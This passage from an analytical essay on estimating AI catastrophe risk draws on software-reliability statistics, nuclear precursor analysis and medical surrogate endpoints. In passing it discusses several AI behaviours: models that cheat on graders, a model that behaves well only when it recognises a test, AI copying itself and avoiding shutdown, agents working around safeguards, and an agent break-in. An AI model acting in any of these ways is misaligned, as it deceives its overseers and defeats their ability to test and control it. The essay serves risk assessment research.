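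An account is worth much less if no evidence supports its numbers. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne described four ways in which humanity might survive extremely powerful AI: technical barriers prevent it, a ban prevents it, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people detect and disable the dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 6.25%. Grossi (2025) showed in *What are the odds?* how much this figure depends on the way one divides up the possibilities. Some methods of detecting dangerous AI would rely on trustworthy AI, so they would fail if nobody could build any. Allowing for that raises the figure to about 9.4%. Adding a catch-all for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of halves the original figure to about 3.1%, and splitting the catch-all into four lowers it to 0.39%. The highest figure is 24 times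 the lowest, although none of the changes is based on new evidence about AI.

Developers may appeal instead to their track record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out how far a good record can go. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no idea how often it would succeed, the probability that it succeeds next time is:

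(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes out of ten leave about an 8% chance that the next product fails. Reducing that to 1 in 1,000 would take 998 successes in a row. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

Expert judgement is easy to collect but varies a great deal with the question and the people asked. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk if present trends continue. At 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe from those 18 risks in five years would be about 85% if they were independent, and 10% if they all happened together or not at all.

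Surveys about extinction concern a much worse outcome. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on nearly the same question among people surveyed before a Harvard event on the subject. They had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but encourages analysts to express uncertainty in other ways too.

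### Can evidence bring different priors together?

People who disagree about AI catastrophe do not seem to converge much by talking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 in which 22 participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Half were worried experts, whose median estimate started at 25%. The other half were mostly superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), and their median started at 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project.

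Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for their disagreement. They started from different assumptions. The doubters expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group gave such reasoning more weight, and noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

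*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a LessWrong post, argues that this kind of disagreement would persist even between perfect reasoners. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework would give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it. The post argues that for AI, a framework that predicts doom and one that predicts safety can fit the evidence so far equally well, so everyone keeps their original prior.

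The same evidence can even move people's estimates in opposite directions. In the post's example, a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws. One person concludes that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it and raises their estimate of doom. Another expects the scare to bring regulation in time and lowers theirs.

A commenter on the post imagined a Moon-sized meteor heading for a planet that no meteor has ever struck. The inhabitants could still predict the result from physics and geology. The commenter argued that we can likewise learn an enormous amount about AI catastrophe from ordinary facts about algorithms, economics and politics. The post's author answered that the meteor is a new event with a familiar mechanism, whereas for AI the mechanism itself is in dispute.

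That distinction is a good one, but the post takes it too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would not change the priors. Years without a catastrophe count against any forecast that states a rate, and a thousand of them would almost refute a forecast of a 1% annual risk.

People can also investigate the parts of a disputed mechanism separately. The assessor's 10% prior was the product of 50%, 40% and 50%, and the first number concerned a general tendency to break rules. The two-grader trial described earlier would provide evidence about whether training creates such a tendency. If that and similar work raised the first number to 80%, the prior would rise to 16%, and if it lowered the number to 10%, the prior would fall to 2%. Neither change would require a catastrophe, although the other two numbers would remain as uncertain as before.

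The post's remedy is for rivals to agree, before a test, on an early sign of catastrophe and on which way each result should shift their views. One of the best such signs from the Forecasting Research Institute's participants was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average. The remedy therefore works in principle, but the best single question anyone found would remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

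### A billion hours without a failure

The choice of prior can matter even after a long period without any catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem for software whose failure could kill people. Their main example was a rule for civil aircraft that required less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

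They assumed that failures strike at random, at a constant but unknown rate. The assessor's prior for that rate is a gamma distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Very roughly, the prior is equivalent to having already seen a failures in b hours. If the software then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for at least another t hours is:

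((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

To represent an assessor who knows nothing, Littlewood and Strigini treated all failure rates as equally plausible at the start. This is the same as setting a to 1 and b to 0, and the formula becomes:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so someone with no prior knowledge who has seen software run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To put the median time to the next failure at a billion hours, they would need to have seen a billion hours without failure, which would take a single copy about 114,000 years.

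AI developers can shorten the wait by running many copies of a model. A million agents could accumulate a billion hours in about six weeks. But the formula applies only if the test conditions match real use and the failure rate stays constant. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test violates both assumptions, and a billion hours of testing could provide almost no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

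Littlewood and Strigini admitted that complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also considered an assessor with real prior beliefs. This assessor wants the median time to failure to be at least a million hours, but can test for only 1,000. A test with no failures meets that requirement if the prior has, for example, a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Before any testing, a person with this prior already gives the software a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raises that only to 50%. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance before testing is 49.9%. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an assessor who believes in a million-hour system after 1,000 hours of testing must have believed in it before the test.

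This is slightly too strong. With b = 1 and a just over 0.1, the same test doubles the chance of lasting a million hours, from 25% to 50%. An assessor with this prior thinks the software will either fail quickly or last for a very long time, and gives it an even chance of failing during the test, so a pass is informative. In general, a clean test persuades people only to the extent that they expected a failure. A thousand hours without incident should reassure someone who thinks a dangerous AI agent would probably have caused a catastrophe by then, but hardly anyone thinks that.

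Finding and fixing faults does not remove the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command system in which, after 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Frequent faults show up first and engineers fix them. The rare faults that remain take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Developers who train away each kind of cheating as testers discover it may well see the same pattern.

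Combining a good track record with a clean test helps only a little. Littlewood and Strigini found that a reasonable assessor would gain only modest confidence from the track record and, using that as the prior for the test, would end up somewhat more confident than with no prior knowledge.

The retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) concludes that the original paper's basic message still held. Other engineers had often cited that paper as setting a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The retrospective rejects that reading because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test set-up was sound and whether the program that checked each run marked it correctly as a pass or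 a failure.

Some people had used Littlewood and Strigini's work to argue that, since nobody can demonstrate a rate of one in a billion, regulators are right to certify aircraft software without asking for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini objected to this too, replying that one benefit of doing the calculation is that it can show when the grounds for confidence are limited.

### Start from a partial belief and assume the worst

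Few people could honestly choose a and b for an AI model. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a belief the assessor can defend, such as being 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to work; for an AI agent, it could be a task. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the worst answer to the assessor's question.

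The idea grew out of the safety assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. British experts could not agree that its protection software met the original requirement of one failure in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant showed that one in 1,000 would be enough. Some of the reasoning seemed to be that if experts were fairly confident in the stricter figure, they could safely assume the weaker one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) investigates when such reasoning is valid.

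Before any testing, it gives very little. The worst prior consistent with the assessor's belief puts 90% on a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000, and the other 10% on a system that fails every time. The average failure probability is then:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10009

Almost all of that comes from the 10% doubt. The assessor would need to be 99.91% confident in the 1-in-10,000 figure to guarantee an average of 1 in 1,000 without testing.

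Now suppose that the system handles 1,000 demands without failing. It clearly does not fail every time, so the worst prior has to put the 10% somewhere else. A high failure probability would do more damage but would probably have shown up in the tests, while a low one could easily have escaped notice but does little damage. The worst compromise is about 0.00114, or 1 failure in 880 demands. A system that bad would get through the tests 32% of the time, compared with 90% for a system that fails once in 10,000. Bayes' rule therefore cuts the doubt from 10% to about 3.8%, and the new average is:

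0.962 × 0.0001 + 0.038 × 0.00114 ≈ 0.00014

A thousand clean demands have reduced the worst-case average by a factor of about 700, far more than you might expect from the billion-hour example. But further testing adds very little, as the middle column of the table shows.

| Demands without failure | Worst-case failures per million demands | The same, with a 10% chance that the system cannot fail |
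|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,090 | 100,080 |
| 1,000 | 139 | 127 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 79 |
| 100,000 | 100.4 | 10 |

The middle column can never fall below 100, however long the tests go on. The assessor said only that the failure probability was probably no more than 1 in 10,000, and the worst reading of that is exactly 1 in 10,000. Every possibility in the worst prior is at least that bad, and Bayes' rule can move probability only among the possibilities the prior contains, so the average must be at least that bad too. This holds even after a million demands without a failure, though a system that fails once in 10,000 demands would have practically no chance of achieving that.

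To get below the bound, the assessor has to specify more of the prior. Bishop and colleagues suggest giving some probability to the system having no faults at all. In the right-hand column, 10 of the assessor's 90 percentage points go to that possibility, again with the worst assumptions about everything else, and the average keeps falling as tests accumulate. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find this belief easier to justify than a precise probability for some tiny failure rate, since it can rest on a simple design and formal proofs of correctness. A large AI model doesn't have a simple design, and the nearest equivalent is the argument in Google DeepMind's safety case that its model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme.

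*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, shows that no single prior is the most conservative for every question, and that using the most conservative prior for one question to answer another leads to unjustified optimism. In the example above, suppose the assessor asks how likely the system is to survive another 10,000 demands after passing the first 1,000. The prior that was worst for the average gives 35.4%, which slightly overstates the chance of survival in the true worst case, 34.1%.

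Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, make the same point with a more general solution. They also warn that the calculations assume each demand is an independent trial, while failures in real software often come in clusters. Earlier work with the method found that even small departures from independence can greatly affect the results. AI agents that copy one another's behaviour would clearly violate the independence assumption.

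The evidence also falls short of justifying the 90%. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident in the 1-in-10,000 figure because the developers followed a strict safety standard, but they state that they don't endorse this argument. Conservative inference keeps assessors from reading too much into a stated belief, but it can't correct for a belief that was unjustified to begin with.

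### What the prior still decides

An assessor can justify a prior instead of making up a number. They can divide it into parts, test the parts that concern present models, state only as much as they can defend, and then show the worst result consistent with those statements. If a company's safety claim still holds after this process, critics have to dispute a specific belief rather than the whole assessment.

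But sceptics are right that the prior matters a great deal when the failure is very rare. Suppose a company wants to claim that its agent causes fewer than one catastrophe per billion tasks. If its only stated prior belief is 90% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, no amount of failure-free testing could support the claim under conservative inference. The company would first have to justify some confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, or that catastrophe is impossible, and that confidence could not come from its tests.

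The same is true of alarming claims. Suppose both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project learned of a bad cheating result and agreed that it had a likelihood ratio of 3 for an existential catastrophe. The worried group's estimate would rise from 20% to about 43%, and the doubters' from 0.12% to about 0.36%. The doubters would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach the worried group's starting estimate of 20%.

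## Learn from nuclear power, where precursors were given probabilities

Defenders can base a prior on analogues from other fields as well as on theory. The most developed analogue is the Accident Sequence Precursor programme of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its analysts study events that left a reactor unharmed and calculate how close each came to core damage, meaning damage to the nuclear fuel from overheating.

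In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, Sattison (2004) recounts that a review committee advised the NRC in 1978 to analyse precursors as they occurred, but that the NRC only set up the programme in the summer of 1979. That was too late to forecast the accident that made the programme urgent. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had overheated and badly damaged its core.

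### How an event gets its probability

US law requires nuclear plants to report safety failures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, reviewed 529 in detail and classed 169 events as precursors. Some were unusual events that force a plant to rely on its safety systems, such as a total loss of outside power. In others, one safety function had failed completely or several had partly failed.

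The analysts then place each precursor in an event tree, a diagram that starts with an initiating event and branches wherever a safety function could work or fail. Every path ends in either a safe reactor or core damage. If a function actually failed, the analysts set its failure probability to the chance that operators would not have restored it in time. If it worked or wasn't needed, they use an average failure probability. They multiply the probabilities along each path to core damage and add the results. The total is the conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong.

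The averages come from ordinary tests and operation. In a 1984 follow-up, also titled *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues calculated the average for auxiliary feedwater, the backup water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. They found eight failures in 288 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Operators could probably have fixed some of these in time, so the eight counted as only 2.14 failures. Plants had called on the system an estimated 7,862 times, mostly in tests, which gives an average failure probability of about 2.7 in 10,000.

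In one of their worked examples, a plant loses outside power, with a 0.34 chance that operators fail to restore it in time. Almost all the danger then comes from two paths. In one, emergency power works but auxiliary feedwater fails. The plant has high-pressure pumps that might still cool the reactor, but no procedure for using them this way, so the analysts count that option as certain to fail:

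0.34 × 0.00027 × 1 = 0.000092

In the other path, emergency power fails, and auxiliary feedwater then has a 0.12 chance of failing too:

0.34 × 0.00036 × 0.12 = 0.000015

The total is about 0.000107, or 1 in 9,300. If the plant had a procedure for the high-pressure pumps that failed only 34% of the time, the total would fall to about 0.000046. The tree therefore shows both how dangerous the event was and which repair would help most.

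When a safety system fails but nothing else is wrong, analysts include the chance that an initiating event would have happened before the system was repaired. In another example from Cottrell and colleagues, a fault disabled emergency power for 7.5 hours. The chance of a lasting loss of outside power in those hours was 2.4 in 100,000, and the chance of core damage came to about 7 in 10 million. That would no longer count as a precursor, because the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the minimum probability of core damage at 1 in a million. It calls an event a "significant precursor" if the probability is at least 1 in 1,000.

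### From single events to an accident rate

If a certain kind of event leads to core damage once in 100 times, then 100 such events should produce one accident on average. Each can therefore count as a hundredth of an accident, even if none has happened yet. This gives a simple estimate of the accident rate:

accidents per reactor-year ≈ sum of the conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years observed

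Suppose a group of reactors runs for 500 reactor-years and has three precursors, with probabilities of 0.03, 0.004 and 0.001. Their sum is 0.035, so the estimated rate is 0.035 ÷ 500, or 0.7 per 10,000 reactor-years.

Minarick and Kukielka estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979. Cottrell and colleagues report a revised figure of 2.3. For 1980 and 1981, they found 58 precursors in about 8,400 reports and estimated a rate of 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors would have an accident about every four years at the revised rate for 1969 to 1979, and about every 60 years at the 1980–81 rate.

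These figures are inexact because they depend heavily on engineering judgement about how often operators would have fixed a failure in time. Cottrell and colleagues used a value of 0.34 for failures that someone could probably repair at the equipment but not from the control room. Varying that value alone from 0.1 to 0.8 moved the 1980–81 estimate from 0.67 to 3.9 in 10,000.

The method can also count the same failures twice. Suppose a safety function fails in 2 of 100 initiating events, and each failure would cause an accident. The correct total is 2 accidents. But the analysts also give the other 98 events a 2% chance of failure, based on those same two failures, which adds another 1.96. Cottrell and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also acknowledge a bias in the opposite direction, because plants did not report every relevant event. They added an estimate for losses of the main water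 supply, which plants did not usually have to report.

Even the outcome is partly a proxy for actual core damage. Cottrell and colleagues count a path as "potential severe core damage" if the plant's cooling falls below a minimum requirement, although a real core might survive that. Some of the accidents in their estimate would therefore have done no damage.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

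The Three Mile Island accident accounted for about half of Minarick and Kukielka's original estimate. An estimate that includes the accident can't show that precursors would have predicted it, so a fairer test uses only earlier events.

The NRC's 2024 description lists every significant precursor since 1969, and 36 of them came before the accident. Their probabilities add up to about 0.96, so based on the precursors alone, the industry should already have expected about one core damage accident. This is the defenders' best evidence from nuclear power. Dividing that sum by the roughly 860 US reactor-years before 1980 gives a rate of about 1.1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The true rate would be somewhat higher, because some of those reactor-years came before the list begins or after the accident.

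But nobody did this calculation at the time, and the people who later assigned the probabilities knew about Three Mile Island. Most of the sum also comes from two events. A fire at Browns Ferry in 1975, started by an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks, contributes 0.4, and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978 contributes 0.3. If both figures were ten times too high, the corrected total would be about 0.33.

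The event that most resembled Three Mile Island hardly affects the total. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water because an instrument seemed to show that the system had plenty. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at low power and was unharmed.

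At Three Mile Island, a valve of the same kind stuck open for more than two hours, and operators again cut back the emergency water, this time on a reactor that had been running at nearly full power. The presidential commission on the accident found that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, had warned more than a year earlier that operators needed clearer instructions. Three Mile Island had not received any new instructions by the time of the accident.

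The NRC's list gives the 1977 Davis-Besse event a probability of 1 in 1,000, tied with six others for the lowest of the 36. Anyone who used those probabilities to decide which event to investigate first would probably have chosen Browns Ferry or Rancho Seco. The precursors gave a reasonable idea of how often to expect an accident, but ranking them did little to show which accident would come first. The warning from Davis-Besse came from an engineer who understood the operators' mistake.

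### Testing the estimates against later experience

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, count about 3,440 US reactor-years since 1980, without any core damage accident. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is:

e^(−rate × reactor-years)

| Accidents per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 3,440 reactor-years | Chance of none |
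|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.34 | 71% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.034 | 97% |

By the usual 5% standard, the record rejects any rate above about 1 in 1,150. That includes the 1969–79 rate of 2.3 in 1,000 as a description of later years, which is unsurprising because the industry changed its equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island. The record is consistent with the 1980–81 estimate of 1.6 in 10,000, which implies a 58% chance of no accidents. But this is a weak test, because the record would also be consistent with a rate five times higher.

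About 95 US reactors have run in most years since 2018, so the total is probably now above 4,000 reactor-years. This would reduce the first probability in the table to below 2% and hardly change the others.

The record is even less useful for distinguishing between the two lower rates. An accident-free record is only 1.36 times as probable at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in 10,000. A likelihood ratio of 10 would take about 26,000 reactor-years without an accident, or about 270 years with 95 reactors.

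Worldwide experience is more informative. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami caused all three at Fukushima, so it is reasonable to count them as one event, which leaves three events in total. If the rate were constant at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more events would be about 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 10,000, it would be about 19%. The lower rate is therefore far too optimistic as a historical average, though it might still be right for the safest modern plants.

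We can also test the event probabilities directly. The NRC's list of significant precursors covers events through 2023 and leaves out Three Mile Island itself. The probabilities of these precursors add up to about 1.1 expected accidents, and one accident happened. That is a good match, but one accident is compatible with a true expected number from about 0.05 to 4.7 (a 90% interval). The probabilities could be 20 times too high on average, or about four times too low, and this test would probably not reveal it.

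The trend is hard to measure too. The 1980–81 estimate was 14 times lower than the revised one for 1969–79, but Cottrell and colleagues treat this only as a sign of a downward trend. Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco make up about 85% of the total for the 1970s, if Three Mile Island is given a probability of 1. With three such events in 11 years, a two-year period would have about a 58% chance of containing none, even if nothing had improved. Sattison warns against inferring overall risk trends from the programme's reports, because the criteria and models changed so much.

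There are still good reasons to think reactors became safer. The NRC finds a statistically significant fall in the rate of precursors since 1969, and the last precursor it classed as significant was in 2002. Wheatley and colleagues estimate about 0.6 accidents per 10,000 US reactor-years since 1980, and attribute the improvement to changes made after Three Mile Island.

### Accident paths that the models left out

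An event tree can give a probability only to the paths someone has included. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's risk models did not capture 30% of US precursors of "non-negligible significance" between 2000 and 2010. The NRC's category of "significant precursors" is much narrower and had only one event in those years.

The 30% figure is a share of events, not of risk. If the missing events were as dangerous on average as the others, adding them would raise the estimated risk by a factor of about 1.4, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. If they were much more dangerous, the models could be badly wrong. The figure also covers only paths that had already produced a precursor, so it doesn't measure the risk from paths that have produced none.

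Looking for precursors partly remedies this, because analysts can draw a new tree when an event doesn't fit the old ones. Cottrell and colleagues attribute about 47% of their 1980–81 risk estimate for pressurised-water reactors, one of the two main US designs, to sequences that their standard trees could not easily represent.

Precursors can understate the risk when the worst path to an accident produces few milder events, as happened at Fukushima. For Japan, South Korea and India combined, Wheatley and colleagues use precursors to estimate about 1.4 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, excluding the 2011 events at the two Fukushima plants. Including those events adds 12.1, which makes the total almost ten times as high. The estimates outside the US are rough, because Wheatley and colleagues derived the probabilities from an international severity scale instead of detailed event trees. But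 a regulator who had relied on the other precursors would have greatly underestimated the danger from a tsunami that could disable several reactors at once.

Analysts can also disagree about how likely a known accident path is. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, compared the published risk figures for Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri, which were built to the same design. Some events were reportedly rated 10 to 20 times more likely to cause core damage at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. The plants may differ in real ways, but it is hard to believe that those differences explain the whole gap.

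### What carries over to AI

Nuclear analysts could have estimated a worrying accident rate from events before Three Mile Island, using failure probabilities they could measure without damaging a core. This refutes the strongest sceptical claim, that precursors provide no information about a severe failure until one happens. But the nuclear case also supports a weaker sceptical claim, that the final estimates remain poorly tested even after decades of operation and several disasters.

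The calculation depended on conditions that AI developers mostly lack, such as thorough reporting. Sattison describes compliance with the reporting law as "virtually absolute", because penalties are severe and the NRC has permanent inspectors at every plant. METR's catalogue of 44 incidents with AI agents is useful, but nobody knows how many similar incidents are missing from it, or how many tasks the agents completed without incident.

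Reactor analysts also knew that core damage requires the fuel to produce heat faster than the plant removes it, so the first event trees could cover most precursors with only four kinds of initiating event. There is no agreed list of the ways an AI agent could cause a catastrophe, or of the safeguards that would all have to fail first. An analyst could draw an event tree for the Hugging Face break-in, starting from the agents' access to the production database, but would have to guess most of the later branches.

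Reactors are also similar enough for analysts to pool their data. The estimate for auxiliary feedwater combined 288 reactor-years of records from many plants, on the assumption that their systems were roughly comparable. AI models differ more from one another, and developers replace them much faster.

Safeguards against AI agents may also be more likely to fail together than nuclear safety systems, because an AI agent, unlike a pump, might look for a way around the next safeguard. Cottrell and colleagues allowed for shared causes of failure, such as bad maintenance, by assuming that 12% of failures in a partly failed system would affect its backup too. In the earlier example of two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, this would raise the chance of both failing from 1% to about 2.1%. Nobody has measured the corresponding percentage for AI agents.

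The nuclear analogy fits real incidents better than it fits the cheating claim. At Davis-Besse and Browns Ferry, part of an accident had already happened at a working plant, and analysts estimated how likely the rest was. The break-in at Hugging Face was this kind of event. A cheating rate is more like a pump test result, which is useful because a pump usually works about as well in an emergency as in a test. To use cheating rates in the same way, developers would have to show that a model behaves the same when it doesn't identify the situation as a test.

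## Learn from medicine, workplaces and roads, where some substitutes misled

A cheating rate is measured on an AI system that has not yet failed. Medical researchers have long used similar measurements, called surrogate endpoints, in place of the outcomes patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Surrogates make trials smaller and shorter, because blood pressure can change within weeks while strokes may take years. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. Unlike AI developers, medical researchers can later check a surrogate against deaths, and these checks have sometimes shown that the surrogate was misleading.

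### The heart drugs that removed a warning sign

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have ventricular extra beats, in which the heart contracts before it has filled. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart. Doctors knew that survivors with frequent extra beats were at higher risk of sudden death. Companies developed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would prevent deaths (Leefmann, 2021, *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*).

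The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing that belief in 1987. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 patients who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour and felt few or no symptoms. The investigators first tried three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to find one that suppressed each patient's extra beats, and they succeeded in 1,727 patients (75%). Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. The main trial's design favored the theory, since everyone given a drug in it had already responded to treatment.

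Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo (3.0%), or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. There were 33 arrhythmia deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests combined on the drugs, compared with 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial but continued testing moricizine. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the moricizine trial also ended early, in 1992, because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests.

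The likely explanation is that extra beats were partly a symptom of damage that the drugs did not repair. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the excess deaths to scarred heart muscle and a poor blood supply. The drugs also slow electrical signals in the heart, which can start a fatal rhythm in damaged muscle. They therefore reduced the warning sign while increasing the risk of death.

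Milder, nonfatal failures would not have revealed the problem either, and could have made the drugs look harmless. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that patients on the drugs and patients on placebo had similar rates of arrhythmias and of events caused by poor blood supply, but those on the drugs died from them more often.

The trial refuted the claim that suppressing extra heartbeats prevents death, but not the claim that they predict it. Similarly, models that cheat more may well be more dangerous than others, but it doesn't follow that training a model to cheat less makes it safer.

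Philosophers disagree about what this case shows. As Leefmann recounts, Jeremy Howick uses it to argue that reasoning from mechanisms can be fatal when people don't understand the mechanism well enough. Bennett Holman replies that experts had doubted the theory all along. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. Holman says that a cardiologist with drug-company support led the conference that settled on suppression as an acceptable endpoint, and kept critical discussion off the agenda. If so, the case is weaker evidence against reasoning from mechanisms than Howick suggests, because this theory had less expert support than it seemed to. It also gives AI assessors a reason to ask who chose a precursor and whether critics had a say.

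### Surrogates need outcome data too

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed formal criteria for a valid surrogate. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that the surrogate must predict the outcome, that any effect of treatment on the surrogate must lead to an effect on the outcome, and that the surrogate must capture the whole of the treatment's effect. The last condition is the most demanding:

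death rate, given the surrogate and the treatment = death rate, given the surrogate alone

Once we know a patient's surrogate reading, knowing which treatment they received should not change our estimate of their risk. Extra heartbeats failed this test badly, because the drugs suppressed them but more patients died.

Checking the criteria requires counting deaths in both groups. Even then, a trial can show only that any remaining difference is small, not that it is zero. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

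Statisticians therefore turned to comparing many trials. They measure how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across trials, using a figure called the trial-level R², where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, treat this trial-level evidence as the strongest of three kinds. The next is a correlation between surrogate and outcome in individual patients, and the weakest is a plausible biological mechanism. Before the trial, only the two weaker kinds supported using extra beats as a surrogate.

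One surrogate that passed is the rate at which a patient's kidneys lose their filtering capacity. Taylor and colleagues report a trial-level R² of 0.97 across 66 trials, with a plausible range from 0.82 to 1.00. If a drug slows the yearly loss by 0.75 millilitres per minute (adjusted for body size), doctors can expect the rate of serious kidney outcomes to fall by about 23%. The surrogate works well because nobody reaches kidney failure without losing filtering capacity. But the R² somewhat overstates its success, because filtering capacity was also part of the outcome being predicted. Besides dialysis and transplants, the trials usually counted a filtering capacity below 15 millilitres per minute, or a doubling of the blood chemical used to estimate it, as a serious outcome.

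A surrogate validated for one treatment may not work for a new one. Taylor and colleagues note that LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular deaths with statins, but seems less predictive with fibrates, another class of cholesterol drug. Similarly, a cheating rate validated on AI models trained one way might predict much less about models trained another way.

Researchers could copy the multi-trial method for milder AI failures, but not for catastrophes. They would measure how much each of many training changes altered a model's cheating rate and its rate of unauthorised actions, then check whether the two effects were correlated.

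### Do minor injuries predict deaths?

Workplace safety has its own precursor claim. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 incidents and concluded that each major injury was accompanied by 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. People usually draw this ratio as a triangle, and commonly assume that mild and severe accidents have the same causes, so that preventing the mild ones will prevent deaths. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) notes that Heinrich's data are no longer available and that later studies disagree about both the ratio and the causes.

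Even a stable ratio of minor to major injuries would not show that a workplace's minor injuries predict its major ones. An industry could have 29 minor injuries for every major one with the minor and major injuries happening at completely different workplaces. It would be more useful to know whether a workplace with many minor incidents is more likely to have a death later.

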